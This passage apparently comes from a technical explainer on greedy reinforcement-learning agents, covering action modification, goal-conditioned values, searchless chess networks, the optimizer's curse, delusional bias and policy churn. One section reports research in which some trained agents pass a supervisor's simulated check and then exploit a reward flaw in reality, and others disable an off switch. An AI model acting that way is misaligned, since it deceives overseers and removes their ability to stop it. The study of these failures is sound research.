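In the same exchange, Byrnes describes two motivations for putting on his shoes to go to a candy store. On the first trips, he puts them on because he imagines eating candy ten minutes later. After many trips, he puts them on because his brain has stored the expectation that something good will follow. He says his account of AI risk mostly concerns the first kind of motivation, where the value function evaluates the eventual results of a plan. A greedy Q-agent has only the second kind, so the word "wants" fits its values less well than it fits his main case.

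### How the learning rule changes the target

In the cases so far, the Q-values were wrong because the world changed after training. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that Q-values can also be wrong about the agent's return when training has worked as designed. Langlois and Everitt study environments in which something, such as a human supervisor or a damaged motor, may replace the agent's chosen action.

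The corridor can illustrate the effect. Suppose a supervisor changes nine out of ten attempts to move right from cell 6 into staying put. An agent that keeps trying can then expect a return V from cell 6, where

$$V = 0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.9\, V, \qquad V \approx 0.53$$

Moving right from cell 5 is therefore worth 0.47. If cell 5 also has a side exit worth 0.55, the agent would do better to take it, but Q-learning teaches the agent to move right. Q-learning updates the value of the action the agent actually carried out, so moving right from cell 6 still gets its usual value of 1. The target for cell 5 then uses the highest value in cell 6, as if the agent could always take the action it prefers. The agent therefore learns a value of 0.9 for moving right from cell 5, the same as without a supervisor.

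Langlois and Everitt prove in general that if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, Q-learning with a table converges to the optimal values of the environment without the replacements. This happens because the Bellman optimality equation has no term for the replacements.

Other learning rules give different results. *Sarsa* resembles Q-learning, but its target uses the value of a particular next action, not the highest value available:

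$$\text{Sarsa target: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

If a′ is the action that the agent carries out next, its value reflects the supervisor's interference. An agent using this version, "empirical Sarsa", would learn a value of 0.47 in cell 5 and take the exit. If a′ is the action the agent would have chosen, the rule is "virtual Sarsa", which converges to the same values as Q-learning. *Evolution strategies* try variations of a whole policy and favour those that earn more reward, without learning values for actions, so they can respond to the supervisor in any way that raises the total reward.

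Langlois and Everitt compared the rules in a small test of oversight. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, and one time in ten it gets the opposite of its choice. Doing the task properly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the task and the agent gets −3. The last column gives the average reward implied by this setup.

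| Learning rule | First choice | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Does the task properly | Exploits | 2.7 |

Each rule's behaviour was the same in all 100 training runs. The Q-learning agent walks into the supervisor's check every time it reaches reality. Empirical Sarsa steers the agent away from the check, because its values reflect later interference, but it doesn't change what the agent tries to do once it gets there. Evolution strategies produce an agent that behaves well in the simulation, passes the check and exploits the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt consider the Q-learning agent arguably preferable to this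 one, despite its low reward, because it makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

Two further tests show that ignoring interference can help or harm. In one, a supervisor may halt the agent unless the agent disables its off switch. An agent trained with Q-learning leaves the switch alone, while agents trained with empirical Sarsa or evolution strategies disable it. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions are random. The Q-learning agent drinks the whisky, and the other two avoid it.

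Each test used the same reward for every rule, so the reward alone doesn't determine what the values encode. What they encode also depends on which action the program records. If the program in the whisky test recorded the action the agent chose before randomness changed it, drunkenness would count as part of the environment, and Q-learning would learn to avoid it.

### Values that take a goal as input

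One reply to the devaluation argument is that a value function need not ignore the agent's needs. A *goal-conditioned* value function, Q(s, a, g), takes a goal g as an extra input, and the agents with subgoals that Hyeon and colleagues studied are built around this idea. In the corridor, the agent would store 18 values for each of the seven possible destinations, or 126 in all. Changing g is then enough to send it to cell 1 instead of cell 7. The agent is still greedy and doesn't plan, but it responds to a new goal at the next step.

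A need such as hunger can be an input in the same way. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) define a goal as a preference among distributions of experiences, so a rat in a familiar maze has one goal when hungry and another when thirsty. A Q-function that takes hunger and thirst as inputs can store different values for a hungry rat and a thirsty one. It could pass a devaluation test in which the experimenter feeds the rat until it is full, if training covered that condition or the network generalized to it correctly. The thirsty rats in Byrnes's example fit this pattern, since only those that had experienced sugar water while thirsty preferred its lever. The salt-deprived rats don't fit it, because they had never experienced salt while deprived of it.

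An agent can also store its predictions of outcomes separately from their worth. It can do this with a *successor representation*, a table of how often each state is likely to follow, with later visits discounted. Fox and Loewenstein (2025) note in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* that values can be calculated from it. In the lever example, the agent would store the prediction that pressing leads to one portion of food, and multiply this by the food's current worth. When the food's worth falls from 1 to 0, so does the value of pressing. The agent therefore passes the devaluation test by multiplying, without a search. But if someone disconnects the lever, the stored prediction stays wrong until the agent has pressed and found no food. The agent could therefore pass the first of the tests that Drummond and Niv describe and fail the second.

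In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) set a higher standard. They argue that goals control behaviour and combine both with each other and with new knowledge about the world. Devaluation tests whether goals combine with new knowledge. To illustrate combining goals, they imagine a rat that can collect a large cheese and a small blue one, or the large cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the two routes might take the rat straight to the large cheese, missing both small ones. To collect all three, it has to combine the goals first and then work out a route.

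Each stored value applies only if the agent pursues a particular goal afterwards, so adding the values for two goals doesn't generally give the values for pursuing both. A goal-conditioned function can represent the combined goal only if its input can describe that goal and it has learned suitable values for it.

### Whether brains store values at all

A rat that keeps pressing a lever for spoiled food may have stored only a tendency to press, without the estimate of pressing's value that a Q-table would contain. Fox and Loewenstein review a debate in which critics question the evidence for values in the brain and the assumption that animals compare actions on a common numerical scale. Several of these critics favour *policy-gradient* models, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly.

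Fox and Loewenstein take the criticism seriously but argue that this change of model doesn't get rid of values. The direction in which a policy-gradient method adjusts the policy's parameters θ is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, Q^{\pi}(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \,\right]$$

where J is the expected return. The second factor is the change that would make action a more likely, and the first makes that change larger for actions with higher values. In the simplest methods, the return that the agent actually received serves as the estimate of Q. The immediate reward can't generally take its place. In the corridor, for instance, moving right from cells 1 to 5 earns no immediate reward, so the agent would never learn to start walking.

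Both kinds of model need values for learning, but a policy-gradient agent discards its value estimates after each update and keeps a policy, while a greedy agent keeps the values and derives its policy from them at every step. Devaluation can't easily distinguish the two, because both would go on pressing the lever. The test can show that behaviour doesn't depend on an outcome's current worth, but finding out whether the animal has stored a value or only a response requires other evidence.

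## Chess played by choosing the highest-valued move

Experiments on rats give only indirect evidence about whether an animal stores values or just responses. In chess, researchers can build an agent of each kind and have them play each other, as Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues did in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). Their main agent is a nearly pure example of greedy choice. It uses a network to score every legal move and plays the one with the highest score.

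### Learning Stockfish's scores

Ruoss and colleagues used the chess engine Stockfish 16, which searches many moves ahead, to score every legal move in every position from 10 million games played on the website Lichess. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion scored moves, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years to produce.

Stockfish measures an advantage c in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A standard formula converts it to a win percentage:

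$$\text{win percentage} = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-0.00368\,c}}$$

An even position comes to 50% and an extra pawn to 59%. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of centipawns, and Ruoss and colleagues recorded all such cases as 100%.

The researchers then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the win percentage from a position and a move. The network divides the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins and gives each bin a probability. The move's score is the average of the bins' values, weighted by these probabilities. Through training, the network learns to estimate the results of Stockfish's searches without running a search for each move. In effect, it learns an action-value function for a game in which the reward is 1 for a win and one half for a draw, and the discount factor γ is 1.

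The agent needs a list of legal moves to choose from. When Ruoss and colleagues ranked all 1,968 moves that their notation can express, the top-ranked move was legal in none of the opening positions they tried, in 0.5% of ordinary test positions and in 10.5% of puzzles. Stockfish had scored only legal moves, so training never corrected the network's predictions for illegal ones.

### Strength against humans and bots

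| Network size | Puzzles solved | Lichess rating against bots | Lichess rating against humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million parameters | 88.9% | 2054 | not tested |
| 136 million | 94.5% | 2156 | not tested |
| 270 million | 95.4% | 2299 | 2895 |

The ratings are for blitz, a fast form of chess, and use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 91%. To solve a puzzle, the agent had to find the whole sequence of winning moves. It chose each move separately, so its success depended on the values being good at every step. Memorization can't explain the result, because only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data.

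The largest network's rating against humans is almost 600 points higher than its rating against bots (other chess programs), and the gap has several possible causes. Humans often resign lost positions, whereas bots play on and give the agent more chances to go wrong. Humans and bots rarely play each other on Lichess, so their ratings may not be comparable. Bots may also punish mistakes more reliably. Strong players who reviewed the games found that the agent tended to sacrifice pieces for an attack, and that most of its losses to bots each came from a single tactical blunder. Ruoss and colleagues did not measure how much each cause contributes.

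The smallest network also played Fischer random chess, in which the pieces on the back rank start in a shuffled order. Its rating against bots fell from 2054 to 1539, which means that much of its skill did not transfer to unfamiliar openings.

### Training on values or on moves

Ruoss and colleagues compared training targets by training small networks on positions from a million games. One network learned action values, another learned state values, and a third learned to predict Stockfish's best move without estimating values. The state-value agent tries each legal move and picks the one leading to the position its network rates worst for the opponent.

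| Training target | Puzzles solved | Relative Elo, same games | Relative Elo, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action values | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| State values | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Best move only | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

Networks trained on action values did better in the first two columns of results, but they had more training data. A position has about 30 legal moves, so the same games yielded 1.6 billion action values and only 55 million state values or best moves. When every network trained on 40 million examples, the advantage of action values over state values disappeared.

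Imitation still trailed by about 250 points, probably because a best move carries less information than a value, since it doesn't show how good the alternatives were. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that training on Stockfish's preferences among all the moves would close most of the gap. The result therefore shows that values are a rich training signal, but not that an agent has to compare them when it acts.

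The greedy agent can also tolerate a lot of error further down its ranking. The small action-value network's ordering of legal moves had a rank correlation of only about 0.26 with Stockfish's, on a scale from −1 to 1, but the network still chose Stockfish's top move in 63% of test positions.

### What tree search adds

Ruoss and colleagues also entered AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero in a tournament, with and without their tree search. Without search, each engine chose moves using either its network's value output or its policy output, which rates moves directly.

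| Engine | Highest-rated move from the policy output | Highest-valued move | Tree search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Choosing the highest-valued move added 215 Elo points to AlphaZero's rating and 126 to Leela's. Tree search added another 478 and 440 points respectively, which gives each engine an expected score of at least 93% against its greedy version. The search evaluates more positions but also uses the policy output, so the gain doesn't come only from looking further ahead with the value output.

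Inside the tree, the program makes many greedy choices of its own. In the version that Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, describes, each simulation follows the move with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + 1.5\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

until it reaches a new position. Here Q is the average result found so far for the move, P is the probability from the policy output, and N counts visits to the position or the move. The second term favours plausible moves that the search has hardly tried. The network evaluates the new position, and that value changes Q for every move on the path. A capture that wins a pawn may score well until some simulation finds a dangerous reply, after which its average falls and the search spends more visits elsewhere. A plain greedy agent would have played the capture.

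In one game from Ruoss and colleagues' study, the agent strongly favoured a rook capture and scored Black as better, while Stockfish preferred a knight move and scored White as better. One move later, the agent's scores agreed with Stockfish's. A search that reached the later position before choosing a move could have used that position's score to correct the earlier one.

Braun tested a single small network with increasing amounts of search. It reached a rating of 1,658 when it played its policy output's top move, 2,456 with 100 simulations per move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. The first 100 simulations therefore added about as many rating points as the next 99,900. These ratings are not comparable with the tournament ratings above because they come from matches against a different version of Stockfish.

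Stockfish's strength also depended on how it divided its search time among moves. It was rated 2711 in the tournament when it spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move, the setting that produced the training data. It was rated 2935 when it had about the same total time per position but could spend less of it on poor moves. The 270-million-parameter agent was rated 2299, well below both.

### Searchless networks in 2025 and 2026

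The figures from Ruoss and colleagues date from 2024, and searchless networks have since improved. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025), one attempt to teach a policy network to look ahead, notes that a value network used to look one move ahead still chose better moves than policy networks did.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest searchless result. Its 191-million-parameter network takes each square of the board as a separate input and was trained on games that Leela played against itself with search. The network was rated 2466 and solved 97.2% of puzzles when it played the highest-valued move, compared with 2374 and 93.5% when it played the top move of its policy output. Both ratings are on a scale that fixes Ruoss and colleagues' largest network at 2299. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) had reached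 2385 with an earlier network that also chose moves by value.

Choosing the highest-valued move beats using the policy output of the same network, but it takes about 20 times as much computation because the network has to evaluate every legal move. The better network also improves play with search. The full Leela engine gained more than 100 Elo points when Monroe and colleagues replaced an older network with theirs.

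In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) trained the 2374-rated policy network further by having it play itself without search. Their best version gained about 17 rating points, part of which may be luck because they tried many settings. A copy trained only on puzzle solutions solved 96.8% of a new set of puzzles, up from 93.9%, but lost 258 rating points. Puzzle scores are thus a poor guide to how well an agent plays whole games, in which its own earlier moves determine the positions it faces.

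The original network's accuracy also falls as the required sequence gets longer. It solves 99.9% of puzzles with a mate in one move and only 58% of those with a mate in five.

Several papers, including that of Ruoss and colleagues, call searchless networks "grandmaster-level". Miłosz and colleagues consider this an overstatement because the evidence against humans comes almost entirely from online blitz, where ratings run higher than in face-to-face chess. Lin and colleagues report the other evidence, a five-game match in which the network won every game against a player rated above 2100. Nobody has tested these networks at slow time controls.

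Full engines remain far ahead. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela with search, on a separate rating list.

### Indecision in won positions

Ruoss and colleagues noticed that their agent sometimes failed to finish games it was winning easily. In one position, a knight check on h6 led to mate in three moves and one on d6 led to mate in five. Both moves had a value of 100% in the training data, so their predicted values differed only by small errors, and the agent played the slower one.

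That move still won, but on its next turn the agent compared all the legal moves afresh, with no record of its last move and no commitment to the plan behind it. If several plans score close to 100%, the agent can take a step of one plan, then a step of another, and even undo its earlier moves.

The problem also occurs in positions without a forced mate. The top bin covers win percentages above 99.2%, which correspond under the conversion formula to advantages of more than about 13 pawns. An agent that far ahead has many moves that keep the advantage, but little basis in its scores for preferring those that make progress.

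The values are nearly correct in all these cases. A win in five moves has the same value as a win in fifty, because the values measure only the probability of winning. The same thing happened in the corridor with γ = 1, where an agent with perfect values could stand still forever. Chess has rules against endless delay, so an agent with exact values and full knowledge of the game's history would dawdle but still win, because any move that allowed a draw would score lower. The real agent makes occasional mistakes, and a longer game gives it more chances to make them. If each extra move had a 0.5% chance of throwing away the win, an agent that played 50 extra moves would lose the win 22% of the time.

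The network also receives no game history, only the current position and a few counters. A chess game can end in a draw when the same position occurs three times, so this input breaks the assumption that the state contains everything relevant to the future. A move that completes a threefold repetition can score 100% even though it ends the game in a draw, and an agent that shuffles between plans is especially likely to repeat positions.

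Ruoss and colleagues added a workaround for each problem:

- Before each move, a program checks whether it would complete a threefold repetition and, if so, sets its score to 50%. The agent still can't plan ahead to avoid being forced into a repetition.
- If the five best moves all score above 99% and Stockfish confirms this, the agent plays whichever of them Stockfish ranks highest. Stockfish's search then supplies the consistency from move to move that the agent lacks.

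The agent that played on Lichess was therefore not entirely searchless, since it had Stockfish's help in finishing won games.

A discounted value would break the ties without any search. Suppose the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for everything else, and γ is 0.99 for each of the agent's moves. The mate in three is then worth 0.980 and the mate in five 0.961, a difference of more than two bins. If the agent played the slower move, it would next face a mate in four, worth 0.970, and its highest-valued move would again shorten the path to mate. As in the corridor with γ = 0.9, the agent would make steady progress without remembering a plan, provided the errors in its value estimates were smaller than these differences.

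Discounting also changes the agent's objective. With γ = 0.99, a 95% chance of mate in three is worth 0.931 and a certain mate in ten only 0.914, so the agent would risk a certain win to finish sooner. It is also unclear how much discounting helps in practice. Braun shrank values by 1% for every move by either side during search because many training games were approaching a limit of 250 such moves. The program later got better at finishing won games, but several changes had been made at once, so Braun leaves open whether the discount contributed.

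Leela Chess Zero's developers call the same problem "shuffling" and took another approach to it. *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) announced a network output that predicts how many moves remain in the game, partly so that the search could take the shorter route to a win. Because this prediction is separate from the win probability, a program can use it to choose the faster of two equally safe wins without favoring a faster but riskier one.

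## How errors in the value function become choices

In won chess positions, errors of a fraction of a percentage point decided which of several winning moves the agent played. Much larger errors make no difference if the same action still has the highest value. However, adding just 0.06 to the value of staying in cell 1 of the corridor would keep the agent there forever.

### Errors and the action gap

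The *action gap* is the difference between the highest and second-highest action values in a state. If no estimated value is wrong by more than ε, the best action still has the highest estimated value wherever the true gap exceeds 2ε. The smallest gap in the corridor is 0.059, so errors of up to 0.029 don't change any greedy choice there.

Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015) point out in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* that random errors do the most damage when the gap between the actions' values is about as large as the noise. The agent rarely confuses the actions when the gap is much larger, and loses little by confusing them when it is much smaller. The table shows this for two actions whose estimated values have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ.

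| True gap | Chance of choosing the worse action | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 47% | 0.05σ |
| 1σ | 24% | 0.24σ |
| 3σ | 2% | 0.05σ |

Training can widen the gap. In *Beyond The Rainbow*, Clark, Towers and colleagues (2024) built a descendant of DQN and tested it on the shooting game Phoenix. Its Munchausen component changes the training target to lower the values of low-valued actions further. The average gap was 0.282 with this component and 0.055 without it. When the experimenters randomly altered the colours on the screen, the full agent kept 64% of its score and the agent without Munchausen kept 46%. But an agent without one of the network's pooling layers also kept only 46%, although its gap was 0.264, so a wide gap is not enough to make an agent robust.

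### The optimizer's curse

Suppose n actions are equally good, and the estimate of each action's value has an independent normal error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Each estimate is unbiased, but the agent picks the action with the highest estimate, which is the one with the most positive error. On average, that estimate exceeds the true value by 1.03σ for n = 4 and by 1.82σ for n = 18.

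This effect is known as the *optimizer's curse*. Its counterpart in auctions is the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. In general,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \hat Q(s,a)\right] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[\hat Q(s,a)\right]$$

where Q̂ is the estimate. The errors need not be normal. Waltz and Okhrin (2022), in *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing*, give an upper limit for independent estimates of any distribution, which comes to σ√(n − 1) when all the errors have the same standard deviation. That is 1.73σ for four actions and 4.12σ for 18. The bias is largest when the true values are nearly equal, and it almost disappears when one action is far ahead of the rest.

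If the actions really are equally good, the curse does no harm in that state. The harm comes from using the inflated maximum to judge earlier actions.

### Inflated targets and double Q-learning

Q-learning does this at every update, because its target contains the highest estimated value in the next state. For example, a door in cell 3 of the corridor might lead to a room with 18 buttons, each of which gives a random reward that averages zero and then ends the episode. After a few presses of each button, the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the highest estimate is about 0.91. The target for going through the door is then about 0.9 × 0.91 = 0.82, which is higher than the 0.729 for moving right, so the agent goes through the door even though the expected reward there is zero.

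The door's true value is 0, so the gap in cell 3 is large, and errors in cell 3 itself would be unlikely to reverse it. Fox and colleagues warn that bias spreading between states can make even clearly inferior actions look best if they lead to a region with inflated values. The biases can also add up along a path. If every state contributed a new bias b, the total would approach γb/(1 − γ), or 99b when γ is 0.99.

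An agent that is still exploring will often correct such mistakes, because the inflated value leads it into the room, where it presses more buttons and improves its estimates. An agent that learns from a fixed set of recordings can't correct them this way, which helps explain why the offline agents described earlier had to stay close to the recorded actions.

*Double Q-learning*, which Hado van Hasselt introduced in 2010, reduces the bias by choosing and scoring actions with different estimates. The agent keeps two value functions, trained on different experiences. To update the first, it picks the best next action according to the first and takes that action's value from the second:

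$$Q_1(s,a) \leftarrow Q_1(s,a) + \alpha \left[\, r + \gamma\, Q_2\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_1(s',a')\big) - Q_1(s,a) \,\right]$$

At other times the two tables swap roles. A button whose value the first table overestimates by chance is no more likely than any other to be overestimated in the second, so the estimated value of the room averages zero.

Using two tables can instead make the estimate too low. When the actions' true values differ, the first table sometimes picks an inferior action, and the second then estimates that action's lower value. With two actions whose true values differ by σ, the ordinary maximum is too high by 0.20σ on average, and the double estimate is too low by 0.24σ if both tables have errors of the same size. Waltz and Okhrin describe several compromises, including their own, which averages the values of all the actions that a statistical test cannot distinguish from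 the best one. They also note that overestimation and underestimation are not always harmful, partly because both affect how the agent explores.

Double DQN, the usual version of double Q-learning for neural networks, chooses the next action with the current network and scores it with an older, frozen copy. Because the two are copies of the same network at different times, their errors are probably correlated, so some of the overestimation bias should remain.

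### How much a greedy policy can lose

With many errors in many states, one would like a limit on the total damage. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, showed that small errors cannot make a greedy policy arbitrarily bad. If an estimate of V is nowhere wrong by more than ε, and the agent looks one step ahead with a correct model, then

$$V^*(s) - V^{\pi}(s) \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

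where π is the greedy policy. The reasoning takes two steps. When the agent compares two actions, it may rate the worse one too high by γε and the better one too low by γε, so its choice falls short by at most 2γε. If it makes such a mistake at every step, the discounted losses add up to 2γε(1 + γ + γ² + …), which is the bound. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this is 1.98, or 198 times the error in the values.

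Singh and Yee extended the result to Q-learning, where an agent that compares Q-values directly can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ). For example, a machine might have two buttons, one that gives a reward of 0.02 and one that gives nothing, and stay in the same state after every press. With γ = 0.99, the true values of the buttons are 2.00 and 1.98, so errors of 0.01 in opposite directions produce a tie. If the agent always breaks the tie in favor of the second button, it presses that button forever and loses 2.00.

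The bound is usually far too pessimistic. The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* call it quite likely loose. In the corridor, with γ = 0.9 and errors of 0.01, it permits a loss of 0.18, but the actual loss is zero because every action gap is large enough that these errors don't change the greedy action. For a given γ, the bound depends only on the largest error anywhere, not on the action gaps or which states the agent reaches.

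An exact formula includes both. Let a_t be the action the greedy agent takes in state s_t. Then

$$V^*(s_0) - V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big)\right] = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi}}\left[V^*(s) - Q^*(s,\pi(s))\right]$$

When the Bellman equation is substituted for Q*, every V* term except the starting state's cancels, as with shaping rewards. This leaves V* of the starting state minus the rewards the agent collects. In the second expression, dᵖ is the distribution of states the agent visits, with later visits discounted. The loss is the average shortfall of the agent's choices in those states, divided by 1 − γ.

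Suppose an agent in the corridor stays in cell 3 and moves right everywhere else. Staying in cell 3 falls short of the best action by only 0.073. An agent that starts in cell 4 never visits cell 3 and loses nothing. One that starts in cell 1 reaches cell 3 after two steps and remains there, so cell 3 gets a weight of 0.81 in the average. The loss is 0.81 × 0.073 / 0.1 = 0.59, the entire value of cell 1. Staying only once before moving on would have reduced the agent's value by 0.059.

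The errors thus influence which states the agent visits, and how much harm the errors do depends on those states. Training, by contrast, measures the average error over the training data. If cell 3 made up a thousandth of the data, a mistake there would hardly affect the average, even though the greedy agent spends almost all its time in that cell. The problem is worse in states that are missing from the data.

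### Delusional bias

The errors described so far are inaccuracies in individual values. *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, 2018) identifies an error in how the values fit together, called *delusional bias*. A network with a limited number of weights can't represent every combination of choices. Q-learning takes the maximum separately in each next state, so a value may be based on a series of later choices that no setting of the weights can produce.

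Their example has four states in a row and no discounting. Going on leads to the next state, and going on from state 4 earns 2 and ends the episode. Stopping ends the episode with nothing, except in state 1, where it earns 0.3 and has a 10% chance of moving the agent to state 4. Two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, determine all the values:

| State | Estimated value of stopping | Estimated value of going on |
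|---|---|---|
| 1 | θ₂ | 0.8θ₁ |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8θ₁ |
| 3 | 0 | −θ₁ |
| 4 | θ₂ | −θ₁ |

The best plan is to go on every time and collect 2. But going on in state 2 requires θ₁ to be positive, and going on in state 3 requires it to be negative, so no greedy agent with these weights can do both. The best such an agent can do is stop in state 1 and go on if it lands in state 4. The weights −2 and 0.5 produce this behavior, which earns 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 on average.

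Q-learning doesn't find those weights. When θ₁ is negative, going on in state 3 has a positive value, and this value becomes the target for going on in state 2. To move towards the target, the update raises θ₁, which lowers the state 3 value that the target came from. Updates in state 4 push θ₁ the other way, towards −2. If the agent explores half the time, the weights settle at about −0.235 and 0.279. In state 4, stopping then appears to be worth 0.279 and going on 0.235, so the agent stops there and earns only 0.3.

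When Lu and colleagues replaced the impossible target in state 2 with the value of stopping in state 3, the weights settled at about −0.308 and 0.282. With these weights, going on correctly ranks first in state 4, although the agent's estimated value for it is still far from the true value of 2. The agent earns 0.5.

In another of their examples, the weights force the agent to take the same action everywhere. Always taking the first action earns 1.9, always taking the second earns 2, and a mixture that the agent can't carry out earns 2.1. An agent trained with γ = 1 learns the first action because it values that action as if the mixture were possible. An agent trained with γ = 0, which ignores the future, learns the second and does better. Rewards and transitions are deterministic, so the maximum can't pick up overestimates caused by chance, and double Q-learning settles on the same values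 as ordinary Q-learning.

Lu and colleagues remove the bias by recording which choices each value depends on and discarding combinations of choices that no weights can produce. Keeping such records is impractical for a large network. *ConQUR* (Su, Ooi and colleagues, 2020) instead adds a penalty when the network ranks another action above the one assumed in its training targets. It also trains several versions of the network at once, each based on different assumed choices.

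They tested this on 59 Atari games, retraining only the last layer of existing DQNs so that better visual features could not explain any improvement. Compared with a set of ordinary DQNs that also had several versions to choose from, their method scored at least 10% higher in 16 games, 1% to 10% higher in 19, about the same in 16 and worse in eight. The results suggest that delusional bias occurs in practice, but don't prove that it caused every improvement, since a penalty of this kind may also help by making training more stable.

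### Policy churn

Because all states share the network's weights, an update meant for a few of them also changes the values in all the others. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* that, in DQN-type agents on Atari, a single update on a small batch of experience changed the greedy action in about 10% of states. Over the ten million updates of a typical training run, this amounts to about a million changes per state.

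The researchers asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it would take to change 10% of the greedy actions. The median answer was 1,000. Even late in training, when scores had stopped improving, each update still changed about 5% of the actions, which means that much of the change did not improve performance.

Schaul and colleagues ruled out several explanations. Most swaps were between buttons with different effects, and churn stayed high when they fixed the training data or replaced the moving targets with actual returns. Churn fell sharply when they trained only a linear function instead of a deep network, and a method that widens action gaps also reduced it. They conclude that churn probably comes from noisy updates to a network in which every weight affects many states.

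An agent can play well despite all this because many choices hardly matter. Going up and then left may lead to the same place as going left and then up. Churn can even help, since an agent whose preferences keep changing tries many actions. On a range of Atari games, agents learned well without any random moves after the first 2% of training. When these agents also chose their actions using a copy of the network that was updated only rarely, performance often collapsed. But a copy refreshed about every 1,000 updates kept most of the benefit, so much less churn would have been enough.

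Later work has mostly treated churn as a problem. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) argues that churn reinforces itself, because changed values alter the greedy actions, which alter the next targets, which change the values again. The paper adds a penalty for changing predictions on a separate batch of states. This penalty helped double DQN learn faster on simplified Atari games and improved most of the other combinations of method and task tested.

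In *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026), an actor-critic agent in a four-room maze learned to avoid a room on the best route. The paper attributes this to the same kind of value error. A version of the agent that evaluated each policy for longer before changing it found the best route.

Reducing churn, the share of greedy actions that change with each update, doesn't always improve an agent. In Clark and colleagues' tests on Phoenix, churn was 3.8% in the full agent and 11.0% in the version without Munchausen, which also had a much smaller action gap. Removing the component that predicts the distribution of returns instead of only their average cut churn to 0.5%, but also reduced the score from 330,000 to 187,000.

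Churn stops when training does, since the weights no longer change. The agent's preference among nearly equal actions then depends on when training stopped and on the random seed. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) examines why separate training runs produce agents that behave differently. The agents in this analysis choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where the *temperature* α controls how random the choice is. If the values from two runs differ by at most Δ in some state, and α is at least Δ/κ, the KL divergence between the two agents' action distributions in that state is at most 2κ.

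A greedy agent is the limit as the temperature α goes to zero, where this guarantee disappears. If two actions have learned values of 1.00 and 1.01 in one run and the reverse in another, agents with a temperature of 0.1 choose the first action 47.5% of the time in the first run and 52.5% in the second, while greedy agents always choose different actions in the two runs. Hussing and colleagues raise the temperature wherever two critics within the same run disagree. Across 18 simulated control tasks, this reduced the divergence between runs by up to a factor of 100 without lowering final performance, although the agents needed somewhat more experience to learn.

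### Stronger maximization and learned evaluators

The optimizer's curse grows with the number of candidates. The highest of 100 independent normal errors averages 2.5 standard deviations, and the highest of 1,000 averages 3.2. Considering more candidates can still improve the choice. If the true values are also normal and vary as much as the errors do, then on average half of the winner's estimated lead over a typical candidate is real, and the winner's true value keeps rising as candidates are added.

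The outcome is different if the very highest scores are mostly mistakes. Suppose an evaluator scores 999 in 1,000 candidates correctly, and the true values of those candidates have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The remaining 1 in 1,000 has a true value of −5 but gets the top score. Choosing the highest-scoring of 10 candidates yields an average true value of 1.5, and choosing from 100 yields 1.8. Choosing from 1,000 yields −2.0, because a sample that large probably includes a bad candidate, which then gets chosen.

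Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this kind of rise and fall in language models. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its ratings. They then selected the best of n responses according to a small model and had the large one rate the winner. Its rating followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

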